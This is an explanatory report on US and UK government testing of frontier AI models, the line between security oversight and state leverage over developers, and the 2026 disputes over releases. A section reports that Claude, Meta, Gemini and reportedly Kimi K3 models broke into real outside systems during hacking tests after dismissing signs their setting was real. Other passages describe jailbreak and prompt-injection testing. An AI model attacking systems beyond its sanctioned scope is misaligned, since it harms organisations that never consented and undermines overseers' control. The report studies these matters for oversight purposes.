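# Where security oversight of AI developers ends and state influence over them begins

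## What counts as security oversight and what counts as leverage

Several governments test frontier models, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of their day, for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as hacking or helping to make biological and chemical weapons. The same governments also buy the developers' products, license their exports and can press them to do what no law requires. Testing a model for danger is security oversight, while using a contract or licence to steer what a company sells, to whom and on what terms is leverage. In the United States, the line between the two became hard to draw in June 2026, when officials restricted models from two leading developers within two weeks.

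The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, provides a clear example of measurement. Its staff built a simulated company network and had AI models try to take it over in a 32-step attack, which they estimate would take a human 20 hours. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, from the US company Anthropic, finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI has no power to block a release, so the result by itself did not determine whether Anthropic could sell the model.

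In late June, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its GPT-5.6 models to only about 20 companies, whose participation the US government had approved, Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Quartz (2026) described a staff memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that officials were approving access "customer by customer". A model has the same abilities whoever uses it, so choosing among customers requires other grounds, such as how well a customer guards its systems or whether it runs a power grid that needs defending. Those can be good grounds, but they are judgements about companies that no test of the model can supply. Altman accepted the testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," as Reuters reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

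### Four terms

A security evaluation tests a model's ability to cause serious harm and the strength of its safeguards, which are the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. An evaluation produces only a finding. To learn a model's full ability, testers often need it with the safeguards off. Developers frequently supply such versions to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, which had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

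Regulation is a binding requirement based on a law, with a penalty for breach. It usually covers every company in a class, though an agency can issue a binding order to just one. The Straits Times reported in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did this on 12 June. He told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

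Leverage is a government's ability to change a company's choices by granting or withholding something the company needs, such as a contract, a licence or a quick decision. A government can have leverage without using it, and much of its use is ordinary. For example, a defence ministry buying software may insist on terms and buy elsewhere if the supplier refuses. Leverage becomes a problem when officials withhold something unrelated to the purpose of their demand.

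Informal coercion is official pressure on a private party through threats or requests instead of a legal order. US courts distinguish it from persuasion, which officials may use. In National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court considered a claim that a New York financial regulator had pressed insurers to drop the gun-rights group because of its views. The Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private parties to punish or suppress speech. Whether releasing an AI model counts as speech is an open question, so the rule applies to government pressure over model releases mostly by analogy.

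One act can fit several of these terms. CAISI evaluated GPT-5.6, and the White House offices responsible for cyber security and for science policy asked OpenAI to limit the launch, as Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). No statute backed the request, but its effect resembled that of a licence. When OpenAI announced a general release on 7 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a government "green light", and a White House official answered that "No such permission is required or granted." Both accounts can be true under de facto licensing, where no law requires permission to release a model but companies do not release without it.

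Whether the request was also coercive depends on what OpenAI had reason to fear. Lutnick had restricted Anthropic's models less than two weeks earlier, and OpenAI's managers almost certainly knew. But OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* does not mention a threat. The company called the limited preview the strongest path to wider availability, though it objected to making such a process the long-term default.

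A single office can also have mixed purposes. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks among CAISI's duties. It also lists guarding American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation and securing US dominance of international standards. A bad score for a Chinese model would serve both the security aim and the competitive one, and readers could not tell from the score alone which had prompted the test. A slanted result is harder to produce when a second government's testers take part, which is one merit of NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

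### The companies and the agencies

OpenAI makes the GPT models, and Anthropic makes the Claude family, which includes Mythos and Fable. Google's laboratory, Google DeepMind, builds the Gemini models. Microsoft, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also develop models. xAI is now part of the rocket company SpaceX and is about to change its name again, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*. CAISI has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. A different group signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and audits in September: SpaceX, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

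CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement institute. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced its conversion in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes President Trump's order that agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", after which CAISI became CAISSI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* stresses that nobody in government or industry has a legal duty to act on the office's findings. In the autumn the White House began to bring the office's staff closer, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* and the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

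The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export licensing, is part of the Commerce Department, as are the testers. It can send a named company an "is-informed letter" saying that a particular export needs a licence. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was of this type. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a lawyers' analysis on Mondaq, points out that using such a letter for access to an AI model was new.

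The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems. Under Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026), the NSA's director decides how much hacking ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The benchmark for that threshold is classified.

The NSA is part of the Department of Defense (which the administration also calls the Department of War). The department is a large customer for AI and can shut a supplier out by designating it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that the supplier could endanger government systems. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* recounts that Anthropic received this designation in March after refusing to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

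AISI has no comparable licensing or purchasing powers. It works with other parts of the British government, including the National Cyber Security Centre.

### Five questions for each case

1. What hazard does the government claim, and did anyone measure it?
2. What law authorises the act?
3. What follows from the result, and who decides?
4. Can the company refuse without a penalty unrelated to the hazard?
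5. Can the company see the reasons and contest them?

These working questions come from administrative law (the rules on how agencies reach decisions) and free-speech law. They are not an agreed test, and an act may do well on one question and badly on another. Some of the law behind them does not bind the agencies concerned, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the main statute on judicial review.

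US administrative law generally expects an agency to examine the relevant data on a hazard and connect it with the decision. Test results can go out of date without a new product launch. UK AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the same simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts also leave a wide margin of error. If the attempts are independent, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Anthropic argued that other public models could already find the software flaws behind Lutnick's order, as The Indian Express reported in *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*. If that is right, restricting one product did little to reduce the danger.

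Government actions that share the label "national security" differ in their legal authority. Executive Order 14409 directs federal agencies and expressly states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the result as voluntary oversight short of formal licensing. A developer that declines to take part breaks no law. Lutnick's letter, by contrast, rested on export-control law. Two statutes on the same subject can also lead to opposite results. Anthropic defeated one Pentagon designation in a California court, under a definition that required an "adversary", but lost in the federal appeals court in Washington under a broader definition.

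The consequences of a test result are easiest to judge when everyone knows them beforehand. The June order invites developers of covered frontier models to give the government up to 30 days' access before release to trusted partners, the organisations that may use a model before the general public. Officials may help choose those partners. The restriction of Mythos and Fable did not follow a set procedure like this. According to Transformer, CAISI appears to have tested the model days beforehand, but presidential advisers and business leaders fought over the decision with little regard to the findings. That account draws partly on unnamed sources. If it is accurate, the evaluation was sound oversight practice, but the decision could have gone either way.

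The test of refusal looks at what a developer loses by saying no. It comes from the US doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, under which a government may not make a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right, even if it could deny the benefit altogether. Applied loosely to AI, the doctrine separates consequences related to the security risk from unrelated ones. A developer that refuses a security test may fairly lose customers who want tested models, but losing an unrelated contract would be punishment. A developer's consent is weak evidence that a request was oversight, because companies agree to sensible requests and veiled threats in much the same words.

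The government's case for secrecy is strongest for its reasons, since a full account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. That justifies keeping the details from the public, but it is a much weaker argument for keeping them from the company that built the model. Anthropic says it received only "verbal evidence". The government can also keep its rules secret. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that officials had completed the framework under the June order without disclosing it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

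Without the government's reasons, a company can hardly show pretext, meaning that the stated reason is not the real one. Timing is one clue, and seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that the Pentagon had announced Anthropic's designation before supplying the rationale, as MeriTalk reported in *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The judges had already found that the need for speed justified giving Anthropic its hearing after the designation. Anthropic wants the full court to rehear the case, which the government opposes (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely.

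### Main US events, February to November 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announce that they intend to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain | National Law Review |
| 3 March | Hegseth issues the formal supply-chain-risk determination | National Law Review |
| April | The White House removes CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days | Transformer |
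| 5 May | CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | NIST |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Federal Register |
| 12 June | Lutnick imposes the licence requirement on Mythos 5 and Fable 5; Anthropic disables both | The Straits Times |
| 25 June | News emerges that the White House has asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | Axios |
| 26 June | OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies | Axios |
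| 26 June | Lutnick exempts certain trusted partners from the Mythos 5 licence requirement | Mondaq |
| 30 June | Anthropic announces that the Commerce Department has lifted the controls | Reuters |
| 7 July | OpenAI announces general release of GPT-5.6 for 9 July | Axios |
| 3 August | The White House announces that its voluntary testing framework is final | Wang |
| 27 August | A California federal court sets aside the Pentagon's designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | National Law Review |
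| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds Anthropic's exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 2–1 | National Law Review |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord, the subject of Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) | Crowell & Moring |
| 4 October | Trump announces a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy | Crowell & Moring |
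| 12 October | News emerges of a plan to move three CAISSI officials to the White House | CNA |
| 13 October | Anthropic petitions the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing | Morse |
| 8 November | News emerges that CAISSI officials have received a request to report informally to a White House office | Associated Press |
| 18 November | The government opposes Anthropic's petition | Foretek |

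## How a government tests an AI model, and who directs the testers

CAISI cannot order a developer to hand over a model, so it tests American systems under agreements that developers sign voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk reported that CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements of 5 May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI brought the number of developers to five.

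NIST did not describe the renegotiated terms, but attributed them to the commerce secretary's directives and to America's AI Action Plan, the administration's 2025 policy programme. Lutnick had made the general direction clear in June 2025, when he renamed the office and complained that censorship and regulation had long operated "under the guise of" national security, according to CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Politicians had therefore set the office's priorities well before the disputes of 2026. That is normal, since somebody has to decide what a public laboratory works on, but it would not be normal for them to decide what it finds or which findings others may see.

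### From access to publication

The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. CAISI had completed at least 40 evaluations by May, including some of advanced models that the public could not yet use. This total is hard to interpret because NIST did not name the models, one model may account for several evaluations, and outsiders cannot tell how often a result led a developer to change anything.

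Testers can ask for fewer safeguards because the filters are separate from the model, while the refusals are trained into it. When CAISI measures ability, it wants at least the filters off, because a blocked answer is scored the same as a failed one. A spy who stole the model would not face the filters either. When CAISI measures the safeguards, it needs the public version with all of them on. One evaluation can therefore require two versions of the same model.

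In practice, testers do not always remove a model's trained refusals. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of a Chinese model, also measured three American models for comparison. The American versions tested had no filters but kept their trained refusals, so their scores may be somewhat too low.

CAISI tested those American models by sending queries to a cloud service. This lets a developer keep the model itself on machines it trusts, but a tester who wants to know whether a model can supply a secret step in building a weapon cannot type the secret into a commercial service. That is presumably one reason the agreements allow testing in classified settings. NIST describes CAISI's mandate as leading the unclassified evaluations. The June executive order gave the classified measurement of hacking ability to the security agencies.

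Officials from those agencies may still join CAISI's evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies. A developer that signs with a civilian measurement institute should therefore expect other parts of the government to see its model.

The tests concentrate on hacking, biology and chemistry. For hacking, CAISI gives the model practical tasks, such as building an attack on a flawed program. For biology, it asks the model sensitive questions and records whether it answers and in how much detail. The office's duties also include chemical weapons, but the GLM-5.2 assessment contains no chemical test.

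The testers then report their findings to the developer. NIST's stated aim is "voluntary product improvements", but the public can seldom see whether any followed. Some evidence comes from system cards, in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies fixed quietly or did not credit to it. Even so, the cards are the best public evidence of who finds what, and they suggest that Britain's AISI finds more.

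A test result can also affect a developer's sales. According to NIST, CAISI has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI when agencies buy it. A developer is free to ignore a poor score, but one that wants government customers has a reason to care.

The last stage of testing is publication, which often does not happen. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) compares CAISI with the US road-safety regulator, which crashes vehicles into walls with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and sets standards. CAISI sets no binding standards, and either it or others decide what it shares. Between September 2025 and July 2026 it published at least five evaluations of Chinese models. They include its first study of DeepSeek, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds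 Shortcomings and Risks*, and one of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it tested in November 2025.

These models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. CAISI needs no one's consent to test them and has no duty of confidentiality, but it has to consider both when it works with American developers. AISI's publications, by contrast, covered only American systems until 2026, according to a former State Department official writing for Just Security. Readers who wanted a government's public assessment of an American model have often had to rely on the British institute.

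### One published evaluation in numbers

Z.ai, a Beijing company that listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI downloaded the model, ran it on its own cloud servers, finished the assessment on 8 July and released the findings on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and that its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

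The table gives some of the scores, in per cent, from CAISI's appendix. The standard errors for GLM-5.2 run from 0.8 to 4.5 points.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attacks on browser software | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
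| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in software | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025: school mathematics | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

ExploitBench has 41 tasks, each built on a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Testers check 16 milestones, from reaching and crashing the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes.

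GLM-5.2's 21.4 per cent is therefore a share of milestones and does not mean that one attack in five succeeded. Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, scored 32 per cent in the joint British and American assessment NIST published in July, but did not reach the top milestone in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models reached it in an average of 20 tasks. Because the patch shows the model where the flaw is, ExploitBench also provides little evidence of whether a model can find unknown flaws.

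To put many tests on one scale, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, then estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI rescales ability for its charts so that every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

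The DeepSeek evaluation also shows how much the choice of tests matters. CAISI reported that V4 Pro trailed the leading American models by about eight months. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model kept pace with American models only two months old. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it chose its tests before it saw any results and included private ones. Models often do well on public questions that were in their training data.

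GLM-5.2 followed the same pattern. Z.ai placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. The model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, but came much closer to its American rivals on the public SWE-Bench Verified.

CAISI's list also involves choices. The overall score in the DeepSeek evaluation weights five subjects equally, so school mathematics, where every model compared scored 90 per cent or more, counts as much as hacking. A model could move up the overall ranking without becoming more dangerous. Officials who worry about cyberattacks need the separate hacking score.

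Small differences in scores between reports mean little. CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing two results that Z.ai had published, yet GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24 per cent in the joint assessment six days later. Different settings may explain the gap.

In its safeguards tests, CAISI sent 30 openly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2. The model refused most of them, even when the testers added the best of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). It refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same kind of work without the stated bad intent, so a criminal who did not state their intent would have got help.

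GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI scored only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, without checking accuracy, so a model that confidently gave useless instructions would look as bad as one that gave working ones. The test shows that the safeguards are weak, but it cannot show whether the model would help anyone make a pathogen.

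A good safeguards score is limited reassurance for an open-weight model, because users who run the model on their own machines can remove its refusals. CAISI did not test a version with the refusals removed, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

A third group of tests concerned hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent reading it follows them. None of the publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that repeatedly generates new attacks tailored to a particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American models.

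Public testing comes closest to a real intrusion in the simulated company network that AISI built. In the joint assessment, Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 to about 45 per cent.

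The testers concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if somebody directed it to and gave it a first foothold. Their test network has no defenders and no security software, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a path to the end. A bank's network differs in all these respects. An official can therefore learn from the test that some victims are in danger, but not how likely an attack is or whether the benefits of releasing the model outweigh the danger.

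NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* criticized CAISI for revealing little about how it evaluates models. That criticism is reasonable for the evaluations CAISI has never published, but unfair to the GLM-5.2 assessment, whose appendix lists the benchmarks, hardware and safeguard settings.

### When tests reached real systems

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had dismissed signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

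Other developers had similar trouble. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed one of its models entered another company's systems during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google had confirmed the same about Gemini. A letter from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites press reports that Kimi K3 also got out of a test environment and onto the open internet in August.

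These cases are stronger evidence than any score on a simulated network, because the victims were real organisations that had not agreed to take part. No criminal directed the models. But the models had instructions to hack something and attacked the wrong targets, so the cases do not show that a model left alone would start hacking.

They do show that testing is dangerous. A tester who switches off a model's filters and sets it to attack a network has to be sure the network is closed. This applies to government testers as much as to companies, and making sure takes money and experienced staff.

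The incidents also expose a weakness in the usual way of scoring tests. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming professor at Berkeley who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told AP that older methods check only the final answer. An agent asked to book a flight passes if it books the right one, whatever it did along the way. A model that solved its hacking exercise by breaking into a stranger's server might pass for the same reason.

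In its response, the administration has relied mainly on the companies. On 3 December officials met the six signatories of the September accord on internal controls. Reuters reported that the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to announce a process to keep their models from entering systems "in unexpected ways". The companies will choose and pay the auditors. AP noted that developers can limit the access of outside evaluators or choose not to use them. Logan Koepke of the technology nonprofit Upturn asked what role that leaves for government testing, and the administration has not yet given a clear answer.

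### Who directs the office

In April 2026 the Commerce Department put Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in charge of CAISI. The White House forced him out four days later, after realising where he had worked, according to a Washington Post report summarised in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. Some officials linked Burns's removal to that feud, according to a June Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

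There is a reasonable case for caution about appointing Burns, who would have overseen tests of a former employer and its competitors. Agencies usually handle such conflicts by keeping the official out of decisions about the former employer. Removing him altogether made more sense if the objection was to Anthropic.

Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over within days and resigned in July. According to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, a Commerce official said everyone had understood from the outset that the appointment was temporary. But in May, NIST had called Fall the office's director without saying the appointment was temporary. Khanna's letter counts Fall among the leaders the White House "ousted", a stronger claim than the news reports of a resignation support. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, and the office still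 had no permanent head in November.

Meanwhile, the office was losing control over what it could tell the public. By 21 May the announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website (Gold and Holmes, 2026, *White House postpones executive order on AI*). White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they completed the executive order, according to Hindustan Times. Nothing suggests that they cancelled the agreements, and the office went on testing. But companies, Congress and the public could no longer check the terms and signatories on an official page.

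In early June officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the new order into effect. Republicans and Democrats objected. On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, to let CAISI continue its work and publish where possible. In his letter, which Senator Budd's office (2026) released, he argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports warn American businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

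The office still published its GLM-5.2 assessment three weeks after Budd's letter and its Kimi K3 assessment a week after that. Whether the letter had any effect is unknown. By November, AP was again reporting that the office had stopped publishing. After the autumn renaming, the office's website still listed the GLM-5.2 assessment as news.

The July reports were also narrower than earlier ones. CAISI's first DeepSeek study had covered censorship, and the Action Plan directed the office to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and publish the results "as appropriate". The GLM-5.2 assessment has sections on general ability, hacking, hijacking and safeguards, but none on censorship. Khanna asked Lutnick in August to explain this and the other changes. Bias towards American industry would not easily explain the omission, since findings about censorship would have embarrassed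 Chinese developers. The published record does not show the reason. The office may have decided to spend its small staff on more measurable dangers, or somebody may have wanted to avoid offending Beijing.

In October Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to co-manage the office. If that is right, the White House had helped run CAISI since about the time Burns was removed, and the autumn move extended an existing arrangement. In November two former government officials told AP anonymously that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

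### Politicised findings, or more weight

Critics fear that officials close to the president could alter or mute the testers' findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result. But officials have demonstrably controlled who leads the office and when it may publish, which is enough to mislead the public even if every published result is accurate. The five evaluations of Chinese models all concluded that the model trailed the best American ones, and each conclusion is probably correct. But a reader who sees only those reports learns a lot about the weaknesses of Chinese models and very little about what CAISI found in American ones.

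The sides people took make it harder to believe that the White House wants to protect industry. OpenAI lobbied to strengthen CAISI, but CAISI lost influence to Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted security to count for more in evaluations. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, warned that overzealous testing by any office could slow the industry down. Self-interest is an obvious explanation for OpenAI's position, since a civilian office that works by consent is easier for a company to deal with than a security agency. The more likely danger may be that security officials keep results secret, including results that would reassure the public or embarrass the government.

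The case for moving the testers closer to the White House starts with how little influence they had. Their findings apparently did little to shape the decision to restrict Mythos and Fable in June. That month, a national security memo on AI threats did not list CAISI among the responsible officials. In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a scheme to coordinate reports of software flaws across agencies, and NDTV noted that CAISI was absent from that too. Testers who work near the decision-makers can at least explain what a score means before anyone acts on it.

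The Commerce Department did not protect the office's independence very well either. The former State Department official writing for Just Security recalled that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while the department's leaders failed to decide what to do with them. Commerce also promotes American industry and runs export controls, so it has its own reasons to prefer one result to another.

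That makes the case for moving the testers reasonable, but the promised benefits have yet to appear. Supporters told AP that closeness to the president could bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money. In November its allocation was still $10 million a year. The testers could also have better access and still be covered by rules that protect their work, such as a fixed deadline for publishing non-secret results, but the White House has announced no such rules.

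Published comparisons of CAISI's budget with AISI's differ mostly in what they count. AP put CAISI's $10 million allocation at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. Transformer credited CAISI with about $15 million for the year because it added half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology. It reported that AISI had almost six times as much, which implies a little under $90 million.

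The one-sixth figure better reflects what CAISI could spend in 2026, while one-eighth better reflects its long-term funding, because the loan will run out. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. By either funding figure, the United States, whose companies build most of the leading models, spends far less on examining them than Britain does.

### Testing in the United States before Britain

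In September, US officials asked companies to let American agencies test new models before AISI does. They have a fair reason, since the American government will want to know about a serious danger in an American product before a foreign government does, even a close ally. It may also not like British testers receiving a version without filters while its own testers are still waiting.

AISI has a larger staff and budget than its American counterpart, and its findings are the ones that appear in the companies' system cards. Developers set their release dates under heavy competition, so if American tests take up most of the time before a launch, AISI may have to rush its own tests or run them after release. Flaws that its testers would have found in time would then reach users.

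Testing first would also let Washington classify a finding or ask for a change before any other government had looked at the model. Testing side by side would avoid this. The two offices did so with Kimi K3, publishing a joint assessment a week after its release. This approach would also let American officials see everything as early as the British do, without making AISI wait.

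## When voluntary review becomes a condition of release

A government can test a model and leave the developer to decide what to do next. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, went further by letting officials help choose a model's first users. Participation is voluntary under the order, but about three weeks after the signing, before officials had finished writing the rules, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

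### Section 3 of the order, clause by clause

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May, with technology executives present. That draft also made review voluntary but gave the government 90 days to review a model, according to the law firm King & Spalding, which cites Politico. Trump called off the signing because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, Newsday reported. The version he signed cut the window to 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The shorter window therefore reflects a worry about speed and does not show how long a proper test takes.

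Section 3(a) gave the Treasury, Defense (through the National Security Agency) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, a different body from the testing office CAISI) 60 days to build a classified process for scoring the hacking ability of AI models. The NSA's director sets the threshold for covered frontier models, but must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The Commerce Department is consulted on the design of the process but has no named role in setting the threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that the final decision therefore belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian regulator.

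There are good reasons for that choice. The NSA knows more than any civilian office about which attacks work against well-defended systems, and hostile governments might learn from a public threshold which abilities worry the agency most. But a developer cannot work out in advance whether its next model will count. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to them. The measure also covers only hacking, so it would miss a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

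Each of the three parts of Section 3(b) requires the developer to come forward. A developer can ask whether a model still under development meets the threshold. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property and against insider threats. It can also "collaborate" with the government to select the trusted partners that get the model early.

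In the order's text in the Federal Register, the 30 days run before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", though press accounts usually describe them simply as a period before release. Public release comes after the partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long they may have it to themselves. A developer that used every stage could therefore wait much longer than 30 days before selling the model to the public.

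The joint selection of partners is the part of the order that could most easily be used as leverage. Its stated purpose is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but early access is also worth money, and a security firm left off the list is at a disadvantage to a competitor on it. The order has no criteria for choosing partners and no rule for resolving disagreements between the developer and the officials.

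Section 3(c) rules out reading the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause is narrower than a White House official's claim to Axios, after the GPT-5.6 episode, that the order bars such licensing. It only withholds a new power, and section 5 expressly preserves the authority that agencies already have by law. Lutnick's use of existing export-control law against Anthropic's models, ten days after the signing, therefore did not conflict with the order.

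Section 5 also states that the order creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government. Most executive orders include this sentence. Here it means that a company could not go to court to enforce section 3(c), even if officials had in practice turned the voluntary scheme into a licensing requirement.

### A framework that companies had to remember

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. Officials then invited companies to a meeting on 4 August to discuss the finished framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. Secrecy law therefore did not prevent the White House from publishing at least part of the framework,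 but three sources told Axios that it did not plan to (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

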